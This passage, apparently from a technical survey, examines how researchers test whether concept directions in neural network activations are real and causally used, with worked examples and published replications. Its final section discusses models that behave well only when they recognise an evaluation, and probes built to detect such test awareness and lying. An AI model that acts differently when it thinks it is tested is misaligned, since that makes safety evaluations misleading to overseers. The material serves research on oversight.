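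In a simulation with ten predictors, 200 observations and two true directions, their test correctly rejected the hypothesis of a single direction in 96% of samples, compared with 52% for an established eigenvalue test. Their test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of two directions in 6.8% of samples, while another eigenvalue test did so in every sample.

These results may not carry over to activations. The theory requires the predictor's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is doubtful with only two inputs per coordinate. In the simulations, Yu and colleagues extracted the directions once from all the data, after finding that repeating the extraction within each part made a negligible difference. With 4,096 coordinates the difference could be large, because directions fitted to the test labels can separate the test inputs by chance, so the extraction has to use only the training part,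 as in step 2. The test also can't detect information that none of the eight directions captures.

Choosing how many directions to keep is even harder when a neural network extracts them. *FlowSDR* (2026), which uses such a network, compares errors on 2,000 test observations for each number of directions, but doesn't prove that this finds the right number.

Keeping too few directions can merge different values of a concept. If a network arranged the months in a circle, a single direction through January would give February and December the same score. Yu and colleagues note that a few extra directions may do little harm to prediction, but many add noise. Extra directions are more harmful in interpretability, where a researcher may name one that came from noise or include other concepts in the subspace. The second problem occurred when the speaker subspace in HuBERT grew to 500 dimensions.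 A sensible report would give the held-out error for one direction fewer and one more than the chosen number, along with the principal angles between halves for each.

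## Testing whether the network uses the direction

A direction can pass every check described so far and still have no effect on what the network does, because those checks involve only activations and labels. Many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so Joshi and colleagues recommend intervening on each candidate direction and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. A researcher can remove the direction, add more of it, or swap its value between two inputs. These tests all run the network's later layers, but their results can still be misleading.

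### Removing the direction

Let v be a direction of length one and m the average of v'x over ordinary inputs. To remove v, the researcher replaces each activation x by

x − (v'x − m)v

so that every input has the same value along v. The researcher then runs the later layers and measures some behaviour that depends on the concept and some that doesn't. If only the concept-dependent behaviour gets worse, the network probably needed something along v for it. If both get worse, either v also carries other information or the edit has damaged the activation more generally. Setting v'x to zero instead of m makes such damage more likely. If v'x averages 20 with a standard deviation of 1, for example, zero is a value the later layers never normally receive.

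If removing v changes neither behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use v, because other copies of the concept can keep the behaviour the same. Suppose two coordinates both equal the label T, which is +1 or −1, and the later layers answer according to the sign of their sum. Removing either coordinate leaves the sign unchanged, although the network uses both. Copies can also sit at other token positions, where an edit at one position doesn't reach them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also mention that some normally inactive components take over when a researcher disables another, an effect McGrath and colleagues explored.

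### Adding the direction

Steering replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output shifts towards the concept, the later layers respond to movement along v, but that doesn't show that the concept normally moves activations along v. In the earlier two-coordinate example, pushing along the filter changed the output of a network that ignored the concept.

Strong pushes add another problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. They also show that even a modest push can work through a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input. Their example has four-coordinate activations and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "class A" if the units' outputs sum to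 more than zero. The natural activations are

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the network's output to "class A". But the only active unit is the third, which computes x1 + x2 − x3 − x4. This sum is 0.5 for the steered activation and zero or negative for all four natural ones, so the network does not normally use this unit to recognise class A. Moving the steered activation to the nearest point on the line segment between the two class A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the output is no longer "class A".

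In an extended version of the network, the same push also makes the output more sensitive to context. A context signal too weak to matter on natural inputs can then produce a third class, and a researcher who tested only one context would miss it.

An unnatural activation isn't a problem if the change lies in directions that the later layers ignore, because it then can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference interventions, sparse autoencoders and a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS) all moved activations away from their natural distribution in real models, but they stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the results. They recommend reporting such shifts and testing interventions in several contexts. It also makes sense to compare α with the distance between the class averages along v.

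### Interchanging whole activations

An interchange intervention needs no α, because the new value comes from a real input. In the simplest version, the researcher copies the whole activation at one layer and position, without choosing a direction.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared this test with linear probes in a vision transformer they had trained to count one to ten shapes in an image. The network had 12 layers and counted perfectly on test images. It computed an activation for each image patch and one for a summary token, and predicted the count from the summary token's activation.

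In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count only weakly from the patches that contained objects, yet those patches influenced the prediction. Huang and Chang copied an object's activation from a two-object image to the same object in a one-object image. The prediction changed from 1 to 2, even though the object was already there. Copying the activation the other way changed the prediction from 2 to 1.

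In the final layers, probes on object patches exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer affected the prediction. Probes on the summary token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images.

The more secure of the two findings is that information can be decodable without affecting the network's output. The weak decoding in the middle layers may partly reflect a shortage of data, because the probes had about 750 training images for 768 coordinates and ten classes. But there is other evidence that the count in those layers was inexact. In one example with three objects, restoring a single object's activation raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The summary token may lack influence in the middle layers simply because later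 attention layers overwrite whatever the swap put there.

Huang and Chang swapped whole tokens, so their results don't concern particular directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested individual directions in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Intervening with a difference-of-means direction at layer 8 had a much larger effect than intervening with any of 100 random directions of the same length. But it distinguished two kinds of task with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so ranking directions by accuracy would have put the most influential one near the bottom.

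### Distributed alignment search step by step

DAS looks for a subspace whose interchange has a specified effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both.

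1. **Write down an algorithm.** It needs an intermediate variable, such as "the first pair is equal".
2. **Choose a site.** This means a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k.
3. **Rotate.** Multiply the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles. R can start out random.
4. **Swap and rotate back.** Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, then multiply by R', the inverse of R.
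5. **Run the later layers.** Compare the output with what the algorithm would answer if its variable took the source's value. If the base is (A, A, B, C), the correct answer is "no". If the first pair in the source is unequal, the answer after the swap should be "yes".
6. **Adjust R.** Use gradient descent to make that answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

Let the columns of V be the first k rows of R. Steps 3 and 4 then produce the activation

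x_base + VV'(x_source − x_base)

and DAS chooses V to minimise the average of −log p(answer required by the algorithm). Only the span of V matters, as with the central subspace. With k = 1, this is the interchange formula used earlier for birth years. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. DAS scored 100% in the first layer when it used eight of the layer's 16 dimensions to represent each pair's equality. The best alignment with groups of individual neurons scored 73%.

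A perfect score on an interchange test doesn't establish that a subspace represents the intended concept. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace that scored 100% when tested for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further rotation split this subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with 98% accuracy, so it apparently held the two words rather than the relation between them. Larger subspaces pass interchange tests more easily because the tests don't penalise extra information.

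The alignment can also fail on some inputs even when the average score is high. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether swaps between them succeed both ways.

Combining values from real inputs can still produce an unnatural activation. For example, if natural activations fill the unit disc, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

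Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, compared several directions for gender in the language model GPT-J, using test sentences that differed only in a word such as "her" or "his". Swapping activation components along probe directions between sentences mostly failed to transfer gender. A direction trained on the effect of the swap, much as in DAS, worked well and carried over to French sentences. A direction from RLACE, which looks for a projection that stops linear classifiers from separating the classes, also worked well but carried over to French less well.

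Removing a single direction makes every linear probe fail only if that direction is the pattern, so RLACE in effect searches for the pattern, although it never runs the later layers. Fabien later became less confident in the intervention-trained direction. It worked much worse when the training data were ordinary web text with names and pronouns swapped, and removing gender directions didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

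### A dormant pathway in three coordinates

Makelov and colleagues argue that a subspace can pass the interchange test without being part of the network's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden coordinates:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The coordinate h1 varies with x but has no effect on the output. The coordinate h2 would affect the output but is always zero. The signal appears to pass only through h3.

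Now suppose x is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, and we replace the base's value along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's. The base's value is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, so we add 2.83 times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base's activation.

| What the researcher swaps | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
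| The value along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along v changes the output exactly as swapping h3 does, even though it leaves h3 unchanged. The variation in h1 determines how far the swap moves the activation along v, and this movement makes h2 nonzero for the first time. A probe along v would also predict x perfectly, so v passes both a decoding test and an interchange test.

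Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Their task uses sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other. If the sentence introduces Mary and John and John is the giver, the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and then in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers. The block has 3,072 hidden coordinates but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. The researchers therefore repeated each swap using only the part of the direction that the next weight matrix doesn't send to zero.

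The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Swap | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, effective part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
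| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, effective part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ineffective part of each direction eliminates most of the feed-forward direction's effect, as expected from the illusion, but preserves most of the residual-stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider DAS useful, but more prone to this error inside feed-forward blocks.

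### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024). They argue that natural activations often vary partly along directions that the next weights map to zero, so even a faithful direction can have an ineffective part. As an example, they apply the check to h3 in the three-coordinate network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the effective part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly flag h3 as illusory.

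That number depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, the swap gives an output of 5 and h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make their objection stronger. The misleading direction v also passes, because its effective part lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and h3 keeps 20%. The check therefore does not distinguish h3 from v in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion more than its argument. The check may be more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which has many outputs instead of one.

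Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, given that the model answers 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that halving a preference means little if the model was already almost undecided. But GPT-2 favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, so a 46.7% reduction in log odds leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1.

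Wu and colleagues also object to the factual recall experiments, which trained a direction on one pair of facts. They reasonably argue that such a direction may just return the source's answer, and that DAS, like any other learned method, needs separate training and test examples.

The remaining disagreement is partly about which coordinates matter. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could rotate the hidden layer of their small network so that v became the faithful direction. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, which they consider less natural. The swap establishes that changing v changes the output, but showing that the network normally carries the concept along v requires evidence about the components on that path.

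### How much the search can fit

The three-coordinate network also has directions along which swapping the activation's component changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does. Swapping along (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) gives an output of 9.3, while swapping the whole activation gives the source's output of 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain such results. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and g the gradient of the output. For small changes, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by

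(g'd)(d'Δ)

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the space, their effects add up to g'Δ, the effect of swapping everything. So swapping along one direction can raise the output more than swapping everything only if the other directions together lower it. In the example, swapping everything raises the output by 4, because the chosen direction raises it by 8.3 and the rest lower it by 4.3.

An objective that always rewards a larger effect will favour such directions. On a sentiment task in six small models, DAS with the usual cross-entropy objective had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of a whole swap at the last activation before the output. Training DAS to match the whole swap's effect, using a squared-error objective, brought its effect close to the whole swap's across 14 models. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than the whole swap at most sites, including some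 where the whole swap had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that the network uses the direction. The whole swap is a useful reference because it involves no training.

The choice of map gives DAS freedom, as does the objective. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if DAS may use any invertible map instead of a rotation, almost any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every output can be produced by some activation. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activation, itself compute the algorithm's variable, and choose an activation that gives the required answer. A similar lookup prevents an unsmoothed language model from having a central subspace.

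The problem also appears in practice. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the two-name task in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and approached 100% only at the end. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned alignment failed on the new names, so the apparent algorithm was at least partly memorisation.

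Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the approach by arguing that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, and that we should judge that class by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. They note that a rotation was enough for the equality network, and that they know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a nonlinear representation. On their view, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a reason to restrict the maps rather than abandon the method. Sutter and colleagues also recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the concept is linear.

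However, even a linear search has some freedom to fit a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed the equality task at chance. It couldn't improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Wider layers contain more random mechanisms for DAS to search through.

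*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, therefore adapts the control task from probing. It replaces the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" and "give", and subtracts a method's effect on this control task from its effect on the real task. Running DAS on an untrained copy of the network and testing DAS on new names or templates are equally useful checks, and neither requires a new method.

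### Using the model's output as the response

Dimension reduction can also directly address whether the network uses a direction, if the response variable comes from the later layers. The researcher records a number the model produces, such as the log odds of one answer over another, instead of labelling inputs by birth year or tense, and then looks for the directions that number depends on.

Running SIR on natural activations with this response still leaves a gap, because activations at other positions can influence the output and correlate with the one under study. Adding random normal noise δ to a single activation, while holding the others fixed, removes this confounding. If the noise has variance s² in every direction, Stein's lemma states that

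average of δ · output = s² · average gradient

so regressing the output on the noise estimates the average gradient. An average can cancel, though. If the output is x1x2, its gradient is (x2, x1), which averages to zero when x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. The average of the gradient's outer products,

G = average of gg'

doesn't cancel. Here G is the identity matrix, and its two eigenvectors span the correct plane.

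Recursive feature machines also average gradient outer products, but they first fit a predictor to the labels. Here the function is the network itself, so one backward pass per input gives the exact gradient. The leading eigenvectors of G then estimate the subspace that the network uses for the chosen output.

The GPT-2 experiment offers some support for using gradients. Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of the attention scores that determine which name the model copies. Swapping activations along this direction in the residual stream reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5% and changed 45.1% of predictions. The DAS direction had a larger effect, but finding the gradient direction required no training on interventions.

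The next step is to compare this subspace with the label's, using principal angles. The comparison should include both the pattern and the filter because they measure different things. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the pattern was (1, 0) and the filter, which spans the central subspace, was (5, −4). When the output depends on a single linear score, the gradient points along that score's weights.

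| The output depends on | Angle from gradient to pattern | Angle from gradient to filter |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0° | 38.7° |
| z2 | 90° | 51.3° |
| 4z1 + 5z2 | 51.3° | 90° |
| 5z1 − 4z2 | 38.7° | 0° |

If the gradient is at 90 degrees to the pattern, changing the concept has no effect on the output through this activation. If the gradient is at zero degrees to the filter, the output is sensitive to the same direction as the best linear detector of the concept. Comparing the gradient only with the central subspace would make the network that depends on z2 appear to use the concept more than the network that depends on 4z1 + 5z2, when it actually uses it less.

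In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in absolute value, or an angle of about 89 degrees, so an angle of 72 degrees would be much smaller than expected by chance. The angle doesn't measure how far the activation moves. The product of the gradient and the average change in activation, g'Δ, includes that distance and directly estimates the effect on the output.

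Gradients depend on the input. If later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an interchange large enough to change the sign would change the output and so can reveal the dependence. Gradients can also have components along directions in which natural activations never vary. In the three-coordinate network, the gradient is (0, 2, 1), and its largest entry belongs to the dormant coordinate h2.

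One way to exclude dormant directions is to replace G by Σ^(1/2)GΣ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance of natural activations, and multiply the leading eigenvectors of this new matrix by Σ^(1/2). For the three-coordinate network, this gives (1, 0, 1), the line along which its activations vary. That direction still includes h1, which has no effect on the output, so the weighting doesn't isolate h3 either.

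The weighting also makes the result depend on the inputs through both the gradients and the covariance. For Llama-2-7B, averaging over prompts like "was born in 19" would show which directions matter for completing that phrase. Before calling them the model's birth-year directions, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation with the same people in other kinds of text and check that the principal angles between the resulting subspaces are small.

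## Documented cases of invented directions

Several published directions failed checks like these when other researchers ran them. Two have come up already: the unpenalised birth-year probe, which loaded on quiet components, and the disputed feed-forward direction in GPT-2. In the five cases below, most of the problems came from the data or the labels, and in four of them later work supported part of the original claim.

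### Vision concepts that depend on the background

Researchers often treat a probe's accuracy as a sign that the concept activation vector extracted from it represents the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this assumption on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained an unpenalised logistic probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

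They then built a deliberately misaligned vector for each object:

1. Run the horse probe on further images that contain no horses.
2. Collect 50 images that the probe wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 from the original 50 images without horses.

The second probe is trained on data that contains no horses. Probes trained this way still detected their target objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The vectors from the two kinds of probe for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object.

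This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the activations of horse-free images are normally distributed with covariance W. Selecting images that score high along a direction v shifts their average activation along Wv. A discriminant probe then multiplies by an inverse covariance, which turns Wv back into v. The second probe would therefore recover a faithful horse direction as readily as a pasture direction. The two probes also share their 50 negative images. If the probes were differences of means, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.5 between two vectors of pure noise.

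In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, where chance is 50%. Probes trained to respond at the object's location started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the "building" probe's output often highlighted the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph.

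Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore came from the background. But no method exceeded 61% on the altered images, so the experiment doesn't show that this layer contains a much better direction for each object. Some objects fill only 1% of the image, and the network may process pasted objects differently from natural ones.

The label should depend on the activation only through the network's coordinates for the concept. This condition failed because horses and pastures occur together in photographs, so pasture also helps predict the label. Testing the probe on horses on beaches and on empty pastures would have revealed the problem. Adding more photographs of the usual kind helps less, especially for a difference of means, because one horse on a beach hardly changes an average.

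### An Othello board that looked nonlinear

In the Othello case, the direction existed but the labels hid it. Players of Othello, a two-player board game, take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

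Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracked the board by labelling every square as black, white or empty and training probes on the 512-coordinate activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network, while nonlinear probes reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

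Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, marking each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe using black and white labels.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when

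ms = +1

If the network stores m and s along separate directions, colour is a product label, like the earlier example of subject-verb agreement. Black discs have m = +1 on black's turns and m = −1 on white's, so m averages close to zero for black discs, and also for white ones. This makes the class averages nearly equal, so the coverage condition fails and a linear probe can barely separate the colours. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by s. Sliced average variance estimation could also find the plane spanned by m and s, because they always have the same sign for black discs and opposite signs for white ones.

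The original black-and-white linear probe got 74% of the squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared such scores with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input. For Othello, the description listed which player had placed each disc and ignored all flips. This floor was 80%, so the probe's score gave no evidence that the network kept track of flips. With the corrected labels, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%.

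The corrected directions also passed an intervention test. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activation at each layer to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had already passed the same test, with 0.12 errors. Their method changed the activation step by step until the probe's output matched the desired board. Its success supported the claim that the network used a representation of the board, but didn't show that a simpler description existed. Wattenberg was an author of both papers, and the second describes its results as adding to the first rather than contradicting it.

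Fitting separate probes to black's turns and white's turns would have exposed the problem. A linear probe should succeed on black's turns, where "black" and "mine" are the same label, and also on white's turns, with the direction reversed.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the board directions after layer 5 and retrained the probe, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. The paper concludes that the representation is unique, but if the network held two equally noisy copies of it, removing the direction they share would have the same effect. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the full board. The network may therefore also use a shortcut at that stage, although changing the board directions still changed its moves.

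### Truth and the word "not"

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presented evidence that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier set of truth classifiers failed when the statements contained a negation.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained logistic probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one, giving an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) close to 0. The probes in the middle layers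 separated true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues had proposed a decomposition that explains the reversal. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is

τg + τp h

where g is a general truth direction and h is a direction whose meaning depends on negation. For these sentences, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence includes "not". So h represents whether the city and country match.

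In affirmative statements, truth and matching are the same label, and the difference of means points along g + h. In negated statements, a change from false to true moves the activation along g − h. The probe's response to that change is proportional to

(g + h)'(g − h) = |g|² − |h|²

This is negative when h is longer than g. At layer 7, h accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and g for about 10%, so the probe should reverse. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers g dominated.

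This failure occurred because two concepts had a correlation of 1. A few negated statements in the test set would have revealed it, and using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training set makes h cancel from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark had found that training on statements and their opposites improved generalisation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. This is consistent with the algebra, because the model determines the lengths of g and h.

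Garg's wording-only baselines support a restored version of the claim. Probes trained on affirmative and negated city statements scored 96% to 99% on negated statements about translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 50%. Success within one dataset can be much weaker evidence, because wording alone predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy for statements that compare two numbers.

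Adding negations did not remove every confounder. In ordinary training data, a true answer usually also follows the instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from instruction-following with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the affirmative and negated statements had an AUROC of 0.07, so it mostly ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as truer than the correct one. A version adapted to chat scored 0.105. Bürger co-wrote the paper, so this was partly a retest of his own earlier work.

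They then added training questions on which the system prompt required the wrong answer. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is partly expected because they designed the training data to break this correlation. A less direct test placed true and false answers after a prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther. The new probe scored 0.976 on this test, compared with 0.885 for the earlier chat version.

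Truth and compliance are still correlated in the new training data. If true statements count as compliant in the two ordinary formats, truth and compliance agree in two thirds of the examples, a correlation of one third. The probe can separate them because this correlation is well below 1, but a difference of means on the same data would still tilt towards compliance.

The restored claim also covers a limited range of statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, and that probes generalised worse as the number of reasoning steps grew. A direction that works for facts about cities may therefore not represent truth in general.

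### Neurons for hallucination

Some claims concern individual neurons rather than a direction spread over many coordinates. A 2025 paper on "H-Neurons" reported that a tiny share of a language model's feed-forward neurons could predict and influence hallucinations, meaning unsupported or false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B.

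They sampled ten answers to each question. They labelled the question "faithful" if all ten were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and dropped the other questions. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty, which drives most of the weights to zero. From 348,160 features in Gemma, the probe kept nine for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for web questions. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628, respectively.

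The detection result therefore held up, but the choice of neurons was less reliable. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the probe must put a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 however that weight is divided. A ridge penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if it is split equally, so ridge spreads weight across similar neurons. With an L1 penalty and two nearly identical neurons, chance variation in the sample can determine which one stays in the probe.

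Cavus and colleagues found three signs of this in Gemma:

- **Close substitutes.** Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron outside the selection.
- **Unstable selections.** When they refitted the probe to resampled data, the number of neurons that two selections shared, divided by the number in either, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. For two sets of ten, a value of 0.47 means about six in common. Resampled datasets share many questions, so separate datasets would probably agree less.
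- **Dependence on the penalty.** At most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked equally high under a ridge penalty.

No neuron appeared in all three selections, and the selections for biomedical and web questions had none in common. Yet a probe trained on web questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical ones. Many different sets of neurons apparently carry a shared signal.

The causal evidence is weaker than the detection result. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only 1.0 point. The reported significance test compared silencing with no intervention, not with silencing random neurons. If these neurons caused hallucination, silencing them should have raised accuracy. It fell instead, possibly because the selection rule keeps neurons with negative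 weights, which indicate correct answers.

Cavus and colleagues say that they refine the original claim rather than refute it. The individual neurons are not identifiable because they are nearly interchangeable. Refitting on resampled data takes little effort and would have shown that the list of neurons was unstable. A more defensible report would describe the whole group of correlated neurons, or the subspace they span.

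### Tests and deception

A language model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers have therefore looked for directions that represent evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) extracted such directions by taking the difference between mean activations in testing and deployment contexts. They compared these probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

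Those baselines don't cover every feature that makes a prompt look like a benchmark, such as a question followed by four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the effect of format on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training logistic probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests of similar length, then using another language model to rewrite user requests in benchmark format. Devbunova also trained a second set of probes on examples of both formats in both contexts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe at layer 24 classified as tests.

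| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the standard probe was tracking layout rather than style or the prompt's origin. Format and context were perfectly correlated in its training data, and the error appeared when they were varied independently. Devbunova trained new probes instead of retesting Nguyen and colleagues' vectors, so the result shows a weakness in the usual training contrast but does not test those particular directions.

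The label is also debatable. A multiple-choice question looks like a test even if it began as a user's request, so a network that represented "this is probably a test" might respond to it too. The 94.5% result shows that format determines the probe's output, but the network may still represent evaluation.

The second probe does not clearly recover that concept either. It was evaluated on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts, and every deployment prompt came from one collection of user conversations, so it could succeed by recognising that collection. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little evidence that it is part of a test. The strongest evidence is that the probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although those prompts are meant to test models.

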